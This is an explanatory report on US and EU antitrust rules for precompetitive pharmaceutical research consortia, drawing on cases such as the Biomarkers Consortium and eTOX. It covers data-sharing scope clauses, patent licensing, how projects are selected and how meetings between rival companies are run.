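The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines on 11 December 2024. DOJ's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* cites 24 years of new court decisions and promises to enforce the law case by case. According to ITIF, the agencies also objected that the guidelines relied on withdrawn policies and outdated methods, risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes, and did not address technologies such as AI. FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

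On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a consultation on new guidance. DOJ's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* quotes Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, as saying that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked which topics and technologies, including data sharing, would benefit from guidance, and which legal and economic developments it should reflect. They extended the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May. ITIF asked them to restore the safe harbours for collaborations in general, for joint research and for exchanges of information.

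No replacement seems to have appeared yet. Most of the antitrust experts questioned about AI companies in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, published on 17 November 2026, wanted guidance but opposed a new exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown.

Lawyers disagree about how much the withdrawal matters. The law firm Steptoe titled its article *Agencies' Withdrawn Collaboration Guidelines Don't Change Much*, although it criticises the agencies for giving businesses so little guidance. Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, noted in April 2025 that neither agency had sued anyone since the withdrawal over conduct the guidelines covered. Steptoe is probably right about consortia that include most of an industry, because they rarely qualified for the safe harbours anyway.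 Joint ventures between two or three companies have lost more. Both kinds of group can still ask the government for an opinion on a specific project, as the drug supply-chain consortium Rx-360 did.

### The European test

In the European Union, an agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it satisfies four conditions in Article 101(3) of the Treaty:

- It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
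- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Companies that rely on Article 101(3) have to prove that they meet all four of its conditions. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether they can, because they can no longer apply to the European Commission for an individual exemption. Under the last condition, a consortium that would let its members eliminate competition fails, however useful its research is.

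Many research agreements don't need this analysis, because Commission Regulation 2023/1066 exempts them as a group from July 2023 until the end of June 2035. To qualify, members that compete with one another must have a combined share of no more than 25% of the market for existing products or technologies that the joint research could improve or replace, measured when they sign the agreement. All members must also have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use, although universities and specialist research firms can agree to use the results only for research.

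With some exceptions, the whole agreement loses the exemption if it fixes prices or limits output or sales. It also loses the exemption if it bars members from doing research in unrelated fields or, after the project ends, in the same field. For less serious terms, such as a promise not to challenge another member's relevant patents once the research is finished, only the term itself loses the exemption.

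For a completely new type of drug, there may be no existing product to replace and so no market share to calculate. The regulation then treats the members as non-competitors and exempts them for as long as the research lasts and, if they also exploit the results together, for seven years after the first sale. The Commission's 2022 draft would have required at least three comparable research efforts outside such a project, much like the old American safe harbour. The Commission dropped this requirement from the final regulation, but it can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that substantially restricts competition in innovation. The lung cancer project might therefore start with an exemption in Europe and later lose it.

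The regulation also covers exchanges of information that members need for an exempt research project. Any other exchange between them needs its own analysis under the information-exchange chapter of the Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines. The main considerations are similar to the American ones, but the guidelines offer no safe harbour based on a number of months or companies, and a single exchange can break the law.

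The Commission treats some exchanges of information as restrictions by object, which need no proof of effects on competition. Its examples include exchanges about future prices, production capacity and the future characteristics of products that matter to consumers. A scientist who describes the expected side effects of a drug that her company plans to sell could come close to disclosing such characteristics, even at a meeting about toxicology. Whether the exemption protects her depends on whether the project needed that information. This is much easier to show if the members specified beforehand what they would exchange and why.

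## Writing down what may be shared and who may use the results

The Biomarkers Consortium has standing rules for all its projects and a separate plan for each one. Lawyers for the Foundation for the NIH (FNIH), the NIH, the FDA and two industry associations negotiated the standing rules in advance, according to *Precompetitive Collaboration in Biomedicine* by Wholley (2010), who directed the consortium at the time. The rules covered intellectual property, data, antitrust, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so the companies in a new project did not have to negotiate these terms from scratch.

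The Biomarkers Consortium's *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles*, an undated document, sets out the rules on data and patents. KEI (2025), a nonprofit that works on patents and access to medicines, quotes passages on licences and public access to data from a version it dates to 2023. That date may only be when FNIH put the file on its website, since KEI's link leads to an upload folder for May 2023. The quoted passages match the undated copy almost word for word. KEI does not quote the definition of data or the antitrust provisions, so those may have changed.

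### What project members may share

The principles define "Data" as scientific or technical information, including raw and proprietary data, but exclude information incidental to running a project, "such as financial, administrative, cost and pricing, or management information". The definition mainly determines what members have to license to one another, so a company need not open its project accounts to the rest of the team. A scientist could mention the planned price of a new drug without breaking this rule, although the consortium has a separate antitrust policy. The principles do not mention compound identities or pipeline plans either.

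In practice, the project plan limits what companies share. Before work starts, the consortium's executive committee must approve the plan, which states the project's objectives, the data it needs, when it starts and ends, and any obstacles, such as limits on what patients agreed to. The existing data that companies bring should be "limited and sufficient to achieve the goals of the project". In the kidney test project, data on doses, protein levels and tissue damage would meet this standard. The disease a compound was meant to treat would probably not, because the toxicologists can check the test without knowing it.

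Scientists can nearly always find a use for more data, so "sufficient" leaves room for argument. The principles therefore add two checks by lawyers. When several companies contribute existing data, they consult FNIH's antitrust counsel and combine the data as far as antitrust guidelines require. The team then analyses the combined data, which should not show which company or institution supplied what. FNIH's counsel must also review the team's binding agreement on ownership and licences before anyone finally accepts it.

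This gives the antitrust review to a lawyer who works for none of the companies. The review has limits, because FNIH wants its projects to go ahead and its counsel's approval does not bind a court or competition authority. But a company's own lawyer mainly protects that company, and might not object to an arrangement that benefits every member at patients' expense.

### Patents and licences

Members of a Biomarkers Consortium project must disclose relevant patents and patent applications as soon as they become material to the discussion, and no later than when the plan goes to the executive committee. The rule covers patents that rely on the data to be shared, and patents that others would probably need to do the project or use its results. It is meant to stop a company from helping to choose a protein for the kidney test, waiting until the FDA accepts the test, and then revealing a patent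 on measuring that protein. Every other company would then have to pay or go back to an older test.

Patent offices normally keep applications secret for the first 18 months, so disclosing one earlier can reveal what a company is working on. Under the principles, members should summarise how each application relates to the project, and the consortium must keep confidential details private.

Companies and universities that join a project then grant these licences:

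| Who receives the licence | Existing data and patents | New inventions from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Others on the project team | Free, but only for research in the project | Free, with no stated limit to research |
| Everyone else | None | For research only |

The free licences go only to the project team. A dues-paying consortium member that did not join the project would get the same research licence as an outsider. The principles guarantee outsiders a free licence only for inventions made with US government funding. Owners may license their inventions commercially to anyone. Members may also challenge one another's patents, and the EU exemption excludes terms that would prevent this.

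I-SPY 2, the consortium's breast cancer trial, shows how a project can adapt these rules. It was designed to test up to 12 experimental drugs from different companies, so it worked directly on products in development. According to Wholley, each company kept its rights to its own drug. Organisations that made new inventions during the trial would give FNIH exclusive licences to them. FNIH would then handle the patents, license the inventions to interested companies and return a share of the royalties to the organisations. It would not own the inventions, which the principles forbid it to do.

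The I-SPY 2 plan allowed FNIH to offer exclusive or non-exclusive commercial licences within a limited field. An exclusive licence is hard to reconcile with free licences for the whole team, unless it covers only uses that the team does not need. It also fits poorly with the statement by Menetski, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health Biomarkers Consortium*, that the consortium's projects do not generate intellectual property for one organisation's exclusive use. Most of these writers worked for FNIH, and they were describing a general policy, so a project's own terms are better evidence of what its members agreed.

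### What aggregation cost the first project

The consortium's first completed project tested the rule on combining data. Its aim was to find out whether an early change in a patient's level of adiponectin, a hormone from fat cells, predicts how well certain diabetes drugs will control the patient's blood sugar months later. Several companies had trial data on these drugs but had published little of it.

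FNIH's *Biomarkers Consortium Completes First Project* (2010) describes how Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Roche and Merck contributed blinded data from finished trials to a single database at Quintiles, a company that runs research for drug makers. One statistician at Quintiles and another at the NIH analysed the data in parallel, as a check on each other.

FNIH called adiponectin a "robust" predictor, but Wagner's *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium Adiponectin Project* reports a modest correlation of -0.21 between changes in adiponectin after six to eight weeks and changes in the standard long-term measure of blood sugar after 24 to 52 weeks. Fasting glucose, which doctors already measured, had a stronger correlation of 0.49. The project did show that four competitors could answer a scientific question together without seeing one another's data identified by name.

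Wagner, who led the project, listed what had gone wrong. The companies had used different tests for adiponectin, and none of the data came from the first six weeks of treatment. Blinding and combining the data also made it difficult to tell how the effect changed with dose. Ten milligrams may be a low dose of one drug and a high dose of another, so an analyst who doesn't know which drug a patient took needs some other way to compare doses.

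The companies also struggled to negotiate a data-sharing plan that satisfied all their lawyers. Wagner recommended making one legal contact responsible for the plan, and the consortium turned it into a template for later projects. Other groups have also tried to shorten these negotiations. The Institute of Medicine's *Facilitating Collaborations to Develop Combination Investigational Cancer Therapies* (2012) includes a suggestion to state at the start which terms are negotiable. The *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2025), from the European drug industry federation EFPIA, is a template for projects under the successor to the Innovative Medicines Initiative. It has chapters on confidentiality and the transfer of materials, and makes a legal and intellectual property committee optional.

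### The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium faced a slightly different problem, because its members wanted to share laboratory methods they had already developed separately. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, a 2007 article, noted that many companies held intellectual property on safety biomarkers. A company that wanted a full set of tests might therefore have needed permission from several competitors.

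The consortium's agreement does not seem to be public, and the available accounts of its patent terms are secondhand. According to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*, companies could patent methods they developed through the collaboration but had to give other members access. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that members would have access to data on test methods and "opportunities to license" resulting technologies. These descriptions could mean different things, since members might still have to pay to license a test. Neither account mentions licences for outsiders, which the Biomarkers Consortium requires.

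According to slides by Woosley, the members first signed a formal legal agreement and set up a coordinating committee, then wrote a document on the scope of the work, and only then shared methods and results. By June 2007 the consortium had sent data on seven kidney biomarkers to the US and European regulators. In April 2008 the regulators accepted the biomarkers for use in drug development. Companies outside the consortium could then rely on the tests too, although acceptance would not have excused them from paying for any patents.

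### Stricter patent rules

Some consortia do not let people patent the results. According to terms quoted by KEI, users of data from the Accelerating Medicines Partnership for Parkinson's disease, which FNIH also manages, agree not to file patents on discoveries they make with the data. The rare exception is when FNIH and two committees all agree that a patent would serve the partnership and public health. The Structural Genomics Consortium, which studies proteins that might matter for new drugs, commits its scientists to putting their open-access results in the public domain without patents. The SNP and International Serious Adverse Events consortia instead filed patent applications defensively, to stop other people from claiming the results.

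A ban on patents is simpler than a set of licences because nobody has to decide what is a fair fee or what counts as research. But a diagnostics company may not pay to turn a biomarker into a reliable commercial test if competitors can copy it immediately. The Biomarkers Consortium's principles list incentives to commercialise among their aims, which explains why they allow patents. The best choice probably depends on how much work remains before a result is useful. A list of DNA differences is useful as soon as somebody publishes it, whereas a liver test may need years of development.

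Terms meant to keep data open can also restrict its users in unexpected ways. The International HapMap Project, which mapped common patterns of human DNA differences, introduced a licence in 2003 to stop users from filing patents that would limit access to its data. Users could share the data only with people who had accepted the same licence, so they could not include the genotypes of individual samples in a scientific paper, because its readers might not have accepted it. The project later dropped the registration requirement.

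The evidence for these terms varies in quality:

| Consortium | Term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers Consortium | Existing data limited to what the project needs; free licences within the team | Its own principles |
| Accelerating Medicines Partnership (Parkinson's) | No patents on discoveries from its data, with rare exceptions | Agreement quoted by KEI |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | No patents on open-access results | Policy quoted by KEI |
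| HapMap | No patents that restrict use of the data | Licence quoted by KEI |
| Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | Patents allowed if other members have access | Press reports |

The terms in this table mostly deal with ownership of data and inventions. None expressly forbids members to reveal compound identities, pipeline plans or drug prices, so a company could follow all of them and still tell a competitor that it had stopped a major programme. A consortium that wants its scope clause to prevent such disclosures has to add an explicit ban.

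### A permitted list or a forbidden list

The clause can list the topics that members may discuss and rule out everything else. This excludes even sensitive subjects that nobody thought of when the members signed. But members have to amend the list whenever the research unexpectedly leads to a new topic, which can take weeks if every company's lawyers must approve the change.

A list of what companies may share only works if it is specific. Woosley's slides list data standards, safety testing methods, "Knowledge of Diseases" and "Applied Science Research" among the things companies can share through C-Path. These were headings for a talk, not contract terms, but they show how easily a list can become too broad. Almost anything a drug company's scientists do could count as applied science research.

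The alternative is to list forbidden topics, such as prices, pipelines and the structures of secret compounds. Scientists can remember a short list during a conversation, and it gives clear instructions to anyone who edits documents before they circulate, as under Rx-360's redaction rules. However, members may assume that anything missing from the list is allowed. If the list bans "development plans", for example, a scientist may think she can still mention that her team has just moved to another disease.

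A consortium can combine a specific list of what members may share with a short list of what they may not, which overrides the first. Information that the drafters did not foresee is then excluded because it is not on the permitted list. The forbidden list covers facts that members could otherwise disclose while discussing a permitted topic. For example, toxicology results are a permitted topic, but the reason a company ran a study last month may reveal its plans.

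### Which compounds to use

Members of a toxicity project also have to decide whose compounds to test and whether to name them. Marketed drugs are publicly known, so researchers outside the project can repeat the work. But a new finding of liver damage could hurt a drug's sales, and its maker may be reluctant to supply data that could lead to one. Marketed drugs also make a poor sample for a toxicity test, since regulators have usually kept the most harmful compounds off the market.

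Harmful compounds are more common among those that failed. Companies have less to lose by sharing data on failed compounds, but they may return to an old compound for a different disease, and competitors can learn from its failure which approaches to avoid. As with the hypothetical lung cancer project, the danger is that companies then agree to pursue fewer approaches.

Drug companies do not agree on which compounds are most sensitive. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012) reports this disagreement in eTOX, a European project in which 13 companies pooled old animal studies. Some worried most about marketed drugs and others about drugs in development. Most companies needed permission from their research heads and their patent and licensing groups for each structure or report. Early in the project, Briggs and colleagues estimated that the partners could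 share only about 20% of the non-confidential data sets in full.

Blinding lets companies contribute compounds they would otherwise withhold, but the other members lose information that could explain a surprising result. A compound's identity may also be easy to guess. If only one company is known to work on a certain type of drug, an unusual pattern of side effects could point to that company. The eTOX partners therefore signed a promise not to try to reverse engineer the masked structures they received. Such a promise works best alongside technical protection, because it cannot undo a correct guess.

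The Biomarkers Consortium has not blinded all the data in its projects. *Critical Biomarkers Emerging From 'Not-So-Sexy' Science* (Borfitz, 2019) describes Vol-PACT, a cancer imaging project that used raw data from trials, including trials of the marketed drug pembrolizumab. This is consistent with the principles, which require companies to combine data only as far as antitrust guidelines make it necessary.

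### Public results or members-only results

Publishing the results helps outside researchers and reduces the risk that a consortium will shut out smaller competitors, but it also lets companies wait for others to pay for the research. Members-only access gives companies a reason to join, but can put outsiders at a disadvantage, as in the hypothetical Alzheimer's project.

Menetski and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Biomarkers Consortium had launched more than 30 projects and made results and data broadly available. Public release evidently did not stop companies from paying for research. But the count leaves out any projects that companies declined to propose because they would have had to publish, and those may have been the more sensitive ones.

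Consortia can also set different sharing rules for different kinds of information. Each Biomarkers Consortium project needs a data access plan that states which data will become public, when and how, and how the team will protect confidential data that companies have pooled. A project could publish its test method and combined results but keep the underlying records private. Outsiders could then use the test but would be less able to check the analysis. If regulators will rely on a safety test, an independent reviewer should at least be able to see those records.

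### An illustrative clause for a liver-toxicity project

The following illustrative clause does not come from a real consortium, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to the companies and markets involved.

> 1. The project will test whether six blood proteins detect liver injury in rats.
> 2. For this purpose, members may share test methods, protein measurements, microscope findings from the liver, and doses relative to the lowest dose that injured it. They may share other information only after a written amendment.
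> 3. Members may name compounds that are on sale or that their owners have publicly abandoned. They may also contribute results on compounds that they privately abandoned at least three years ago, but must send these under a code to an independent data manager, who removes company names. Nobody may try to identify a coded compound or its owner.
> 4. Members may not disclose the structures of coded compounds, the content or timing of their drug programmes, or their prices, costs or sales forecasts. This rule overrides rule 2.
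> 5. Members will publish the methods and combined results within twelve months of the final analysis. Anyone who patents an invention from the project will license it free to members for any use and free to others for research. Others may license it for commercial use, all on the same reasonable terms.
> 6. Members will ask the project's antitrust counsel about doubtful requests before they disclose anything.
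> 7. Members remain free to do their own research, use other tests and report safety risks to regulators.

Relative doses are meant to avoid the difficulty that Wagner's team had. The three-year limit is arbitrary. A longer one would reveal less about current research but exclude more compounds. The clause also excludes every compound in active development, some of which might be the best test of whether the method works on new types of drug.

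Suppose one coded compound badly damages the liver but does not raise any of the six proteins. A scientist asks for its structure, because the test might fail for a whole chemical family. Rule 4 forbids this, even though the request is about safety. With an amendment, the owners of all the coded compounds could give the structures to the data manager, who would report only whether the compounds the test missed are related. If only one company works on that family, even this answer could identify the company, so counsel might ask for its consent first. The members should not simply refuse the request, because they would then publish a test with a known gap that they had chosen not to investigate.

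Next, the laboratory that makes the test materials asks when each company will start using the test in its own studies, so that it can produce enough. The dates could show when companies plan to begin work on new drugs, so under rule 4 members can't discuss them together. Each company can give the laboratory its own estimate in confidence, as any customer would, and the laboratory should not pass on the individual figures. Even sharing a total would be risky if only two companies had replied, because each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

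The last request comes from a diagnostics company outside the consortium, which wants to sell the test to hospitals and asks for all the underlying data. Rule 5 entitles it to the published results and to a commercial licence for any patents from the project, but not to the individual records, which the members could not release without an amendment. The company may also object that "reasonable terms" doesn't specify a price, while members pay nothing. The consortium could answer that members contributed data and staff time, but its answer would be stronger if it had set a maximum fee, or named someone to settle fee disputes, before anyone knew how valuable the test would be.

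## Deciding which projects qualify

A consortium has to decide whether to take on a project before anyone drafts a scope clause. In the Biomarkers Consortium, a steering committee makes the first ruling on whether a proposal is precompetitive. Each steering committee covers one area of medicine and includes scientists from companies, government agencies, universities and charities. According to Wholley's slides from February 2010, the committee checks a new idea's scientific merit and feasibility, and whether it is precompetitive.

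The slides do not define the last of these. In *The Biomarkers Consortium*, Mayrand-Chung, who directed the partnership at the NIH in about 2008, explained that the goal and expected outcome of a precompetitive project is new public knowledge, not new intellectual property. The committees seem to have applied this loosely, since Mayrand-Chung's list of projects in preparation includes I-SPY 2, which had a plan for licensing new inventions.

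### From idea to launch

A proposal goes through five stages:

1. **Idea.** Committee members and outside researchers can both propose projects, and the consortium sometimes issues a call for proposals. At first it relied entirely on public applications, but in January 2008 it began choosing some topics itself.
2. **Concept.** One of four steering committees (cancer, metabolic disorders, neuroscience, or inflammation and immunity) decides whether the idea is worth developing.
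3. **Plan.** A working group writes a detailed plan covering the protocol, budget, milestones, data, patents and patients' privacy. Lawyers review it, and the steering committee comments on it.
4. **Approval.** The executive committee, which oversees the whole consortium, considers the plan's merit, its likely impact and how well it fits the consortium's strategy.
5. **Launch.** FNIH raises the money. According to Menetski and colleagues, work starts only when FNIH has all the necessary resources or a contract for them.

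The adiponectin study followed this route, starting with the metabolic disorders committee. Wagner dated the whole project from April 2007 to February 2009 and listed its length among the problems.

The scientists on the steering committees seem to spend little time on competition. In its instructions, FNIH tells applicants that approval depends on a concept's scientific importance, clinical relevance, effect on regulation, feasibility, fit with the consortium's goals and chances of attracting funds. It also tells them to read the antitrust policy but does not list being precompetitive as a separate criterion. In 2010 the cancer committee ranked concepts partly on whether someone could commercialise the result, and none of the criteria in Wholley's summary concerned harm to competition.

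The lawyers who review the plan therefore do most of the antitrust work. This makes sense, because a lawyer can't say much about a one-page idea. But by the time of that review, the committee has backed the project and a team has worked on it for months, so the lawyers are more likely to ask for changes than to stop it.

### Who sits on the committees

Wholley's slides list 40 members of the cancer steering committee. Twenty-one worked for companies and seven for the FDA or the National Cancer Institute. The others came from universities, research institutes and nonprofit groups. The committee had two chairs, one from a company and one from the National Cancer Institute.

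The executive committee had 14 members in February 2010. Six were government officials, four represented industry, three came from FNIH and one represented the public. However, one of the FNIH members worked for Eli Lilly, which also held an industry seat.

By 2019 the NIH, the FDA and the drug companies had equal numbers of seats on the executive committee, according to Menetski and colleagues. The committee also had a patient advocate and someone from PhRMA, the drug industry's main US trade association. A member of FNIH's board chaired it. Companies and their trade association were therefore in a minority.

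Neither of the 2010 lists includes anyone from the FTC or the Justice Department. The executive committee in 2010 did have a member from the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. That agency had an interest in competition because it pays for medicines, but Menetski and colleagues do not mention the agency when they describe the later committee.

### How other consortia choose

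The IQ Consortium leaves more of the decision to company scientists. According to BioPharm International (2020), they start working groups on their own initiative. Each group and its chair, called a project champion, write a charter and set timelines, deliverables and a plan for reporting the results. One of ten leadership groups sponsors the project and monitors its progress, and the consortium's board reviews all activities once a year.

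In October 2020 the IQ Consortium had nearly 40 member companies, each with a representative on the board, and more than 90 working groups. The board could hardly examine 90 charters closely at an annual review, so in practice the leadership groups probably make most of the decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker runs the secretariat and oversees antitrust compliance. It can warn members about a project, but it works for the consortium.

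Company control of this kind predates the drug consortia. The Institute of Medicine's *Workshop Summary* describes SEMATECH, a consortium that American chip makers set up in 1987. Chief technical officers or heads of manufacturing from the member companies sat on its oversight committee, which supervised about a dozen projects.

TransCelerate BioPharma, which had 18 member companies in 2026, calls itself a neutral platform and points to its non-profit structure. Its website names no outside body that approves its projects. Non-profit status stops it from distributing profits to its members but does not make its choice of projects independent of them.

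Company staff wrote the Innovative Medicines Initiative's topics, so a university with its own idea had to persuade companies to adopt it. The European Commission shared control of the governing board with EFPIA, the industry federation, and could refuse to fund a topic. Independent experts judged which academic group should do the work, but only after the companies had settled the subject. The initiative's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, splits board votes equally between the Commission and industry associations, so neither side can adopt a programme of topics alone.

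| Consortium | Who can propose | Who can stop a project | Decision-makers independent of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers Consortium | Committee members and outside researchers | Either committee, or companies by not paying | NIH and FDA officials, academics, patient groups |
| IQ Consortium | Scientists from member companies | Probably the leadership group or the board | None on the board |
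| TransCelerate | Apparently member companies | Apparently member companies | None named |
| Innovative Medicines Initiative and successor | Mainly company members | The Commission, or companies by not taking part | The Commission |

Some consortia include other kinds of company without giving them a vote. *Initiation of a global consortium* describes a group that studies age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Drug companies pay most of the running costs and academics supply most of the images, and both vote on the steering committee. Companies that make imaging technology can join the discussion but cannot vote, even though they are the members most likely to notice that a shared tool would compete with somebody's product.

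### Members as judges of their own projects

The people who decide whether a project is precompetitive often want it to go ahead. Wagner, for example, led the adiponectin team while his employer, Merck, supplied some of the data. His knowledge of the trials made him a natural choice, and the project seems harmless. But company scientists and lawyers have little reason to object to a project that helps every consortium member and harms patients.

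Supporters of mixed committees can reply that the members check one another. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Art of Managing Complex Collaborations* reports that the founders of the Biomarkers Consortium knew from the start that their interests differed and sometimes conflicted. A small biotechnology company has reason to resist a plan that would help only large ones. Academics usually want to publish, and the FDA does not benefit from a test that only makes companies' drugs look good.

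There is good evidence that the FDA influences what the consortium studies. In 2010 it asked the consortium to find better ways to measure whether antibiotics work against pneumonia and skin infections, and in 2012 it asked for similar work on pneumonia that patients catch in hospital. Menetski and colleagues report that eight antibacterial drugs were later approved, or approved for wider use, based on trials that followed the projects' recommendations.

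This check probably works better for scientific questions than for antitrust ones. The FDA and NIH do not enforce antitrust law, and both want better tools for developing drugs. An academic on the committee also can't tell whether a project will lead companies to cut back their own research, because she doesn't know what is in their pipelines, and the companies should not tell her in a meeting with their rivals. A lawyer who speaks to each company separately can find out more easily.

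A unanimity rule creates some of the same problems. It protects a company from having to share something sensitive, but it also lets one company block research that threatens its product. FNIH does not say in its published descriptions of the committees whether they have such a rule, but in practice the consortium needs wide agreement. According to Mayrand-Chung, it began choosing topics itself to find projects that industry, government, private organisations and academia could all support. FNIH also seeks most of the money from private partners after the executive committee has approved a plan, so companies can still stop an approved project by declining to pay.

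Kidney safety was an easy subject to agree on. As Menetski told Borfitz, no company wants its drug to injure kidneys, and they all want to know as early as possible if it does. A study comparing the side effects of rival companies' best-selling drugs might be just as useful to patients, but it would be harder to agree on because at least one company would expect its drug to compare poorly.

The consortium's own review, which Menetski and colleagues describe, found dissatisfaction with the selection process. The reviewers interviewed more than 30 people and sent a survey to over 500 current and past participants, of whom 121 replied. People complained that approval took too long, that the roles of the two kinds of committee were unclear, and that FNIH sought money too late. In response, the consortium planned to involve possible funders while teams were still writing their plans. This should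 leave fewer approved projects without funding, but it also gives companies more chance to shape a project before the executive committee sees it.

Another worry is that companies will offer only what they no longer value. The adiponectin project is consistent with this, since it used data from finished trials, but Vol-PACT, the cancer imaging project, is stronger evidence against it. Six companies supplied raw data from 12 large late-stage trials, including scans from trials of pembrolizumab, one of Merck's most important cancer drugs. Still, data can be valuable without being very sensitive. Scans from a finished trial of a drug already on sale can help researchers measure tumours more accurately while revealing little about Merck's next product.

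Independent members can't ask for data they don't know about, though they can turn down a poor offer. Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly told the Institute of Medicine's February workshop that he had "stumbled across" a case in which an academic had a good scientific question, and Lilly and another company had the data to answer it. He thought researchers were missing many such opportunities. A committee could ask each company for a confidential list of data sets it might share, but someone outside the companies would have to hold the lists.

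### Project counts and missing proposals

The published counts cover projects that the Biomarkers Consortium approved or started:

- **November 2008:** five projects under way, according to Mayrand-Chung.
- **February 2010:** seven launched, at a total cost of about $14 million, and eight more approved. Wholley also listed four concepts in preparation.
- **2016:** more than 20 launched, according to FNIH's *The Biomarkers Consortium*.
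- **April 2019:** 30 approved projects in a table by Menetski and colleagues, three of which were still raising money. Their text gives a slightly higher figure of more than 30 launched.
- **December 2019:** 22 active projects, according to Borfitz.

NIH Record's *Celebrating Two Decades of Biomarker Innovation*, published shortly before a symposium in February 2026, credits the consortium with 35 validated methods, materials or measures and with support for 10 FDA guidance documents, but gives no project count.

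None of these sources includes the number of proposals the committees received or refused, and records of refusals do not seem to be public. Some projects also seem to have disappeared after approval. Wholley's figures imply 15 approved projects by February 2010, but the 2019 table has only ten entries with approval dates by the end of 2010, one of which covers two studies. The consortium may have approved some of the others again later, with a new date, or dropped some because nobody would pay for them.

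Mayrand-Chung named seven projects that the consortium was preparing or hoped to launch in 2009, and four of them are also missing from the 2019 table. One concerned biomarkers for immunosuppression and another a method of imaging prostate cancer. The other two would have studied tumour cells circulating in the blood, including whether their number predicts how long men with advanced prostate cancer survive.

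Competition between makers of tumour-cell tests could have caused difficulties. *Considerations in the development of circulating tumor cell technology for clinical use* proposes ways to compare developers' proprietary technologies, and a developer might not welcome a comparison it could lose. But there is no public evidence that competition stopped either project, and weak science or a lack of money could explain the outcome equally well.

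The clearest documented case of a project being narrowed is Beecher's blood plasma project, which the organisers restricted to normal samples. They made that choice themselves, so we can learn little from it about how a steering committee handles a doubtful proposal. A consortium may have good reason to keep individual refusals private, because they could show what a company wanted to work on. It could still publish how many proposals it refused or narrowed each year, and how many of those decisions were about competition.

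## Running meetings between rivals

Once a consortium has approved a project, scientists from the member companies start meeting, and the scope clause works only if they remember it while they talk. Most of the public rules for such meetings come from trade associations, and the two sets cited here were not written for joint research. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines Regarding Meetings* took effect on 30 June 2015 and were last reviewed in January 2025. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) last reviewed its *Competition law rules and procedures* on 1 July 2026.

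A trade association such as ABPI can mostly keep to general subjects. It lets members discuss "non-confidential, technical issues" but requires legal advice before they exchange anything a company would normally keep confidential. A toxicology group would break that rule if its members shared unpublished results without that advice. A consortium can copy ABPI's meeting procedure, but it needs its own scope clause defining what members may discuss.

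Research consortia have published much less. Contreras and Vertinsky cite the SNP Consortium's 1999 compliance guidelines and an iSAEC antitrust policy amended in February 2008, but only as documents on file with the law journal. The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), a nonprofit that brings companies, universities and governments together on safety questions, has used a one-page statement. HESI (2020) reproduces a version of it alongside a list of the institute's 2013 board. That version bars discussion of prices, costs, sales territories and boycotts but, like the Biomarkers Consortium's principles, does not mention pipelines.

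PACT, a precompetitive group that studies tools for decentralised clinical trials, has a one-paragraph *Anti-Trust Statement* (2024). In it, members agree to raise any doubts about a discussion and "collectively seek remediation". Taking the problem to a lawyer first would be safer, because rivals trying to fix an improper disclosure together may discuss it further. No research consortium seems to have published a full meeting procedure.

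The most detailed instructions are in *Collective initiatives among competitors* (2024), the French drug maker Sanofi's guide for its staff. It covers consortia, working groups and trade associations. Sanofi also requires its antitrust department to review research and development collaborations under additional rules.

### Before the meeting

Innovative Medicines Canada and ABPI both require the organiser to circulate an agenda in advance. Sanofi tells employees to refuse to attend if there isn't one. If an agenda item is clearly anticompetitive, employees should tell Sanofi's lawyers and ask the organiser to remove it. If an item only looks suspicious, such as a "forward strategy discussion", they should ask what it means. They can also ask for a competition lawyer to attend if the conversation seems likely to turn to anticompetitive topics.

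The agenda for a research project should be limited to specific items, such as "differences between laboratories in readings for protein 3". Under a general item like "updates from members", scientists may describe what their companies have been doing. EPCA's *Dos and Don'ts*, from the European petrochemical industry's association, calls for staff or outside lawyers to review agendas and other important documents before anyone distributes them. In a drug consortium, they should also review slides, since a study date or an internal project number can reveal as much as a careless remark.

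Each company also has to choose whom to send. Pricing and marketing staff are easy to leave out, but it is harder to exclude people who work on competing drugs. Contreras and Vertinsky suggest that a consortium may have to limit how much staff who do proprietary work take part in shared research, but these are often the people who know the subject. For example, according to the IQ Consortium, its current chair oversees about 230 scientists at AbbVie who help develop the company's small-molecule drugs. The consortium also profiles Jens Sydor, who runs a group that supports GSK's whole pipeline.

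A complete ban would therefore exclude many consortia's best members, and a small company may have only one toxicologist. A more practical rule is that nobody attends the discussion of a disease or type of drug on which she is making decisions for her own company. For especially sensitive data, companies can use a clean team, a small group that sees the data and stays out of related commercial decisions. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* notes that the European Commission accepts that clean teams can prevent improper exchanges of information.

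Sanofi employees must also check the group itself before its first meeting, and again before it starts a new project. They confirm that the group's purpose has been analysed under competition law, that it has written antitrust and meeting rules, that its membership criteria are objective, and that a named person monitors compliance. If any of these is missing, they contact the company's lawyers. A consortium therefore has a good reason to write its rules down, because a large member may otherwise stay away.

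### During the meeting

Innovative Medicines Canada distributes its rules at the start of each meeting, and someone reads a competition-law statement aloud before business begins. The statement warns people not to take part in communications that might raise concerns under Canada's Competition Act. Only the rules list the forbidden topics, which include "confidential future business strategies and plans".

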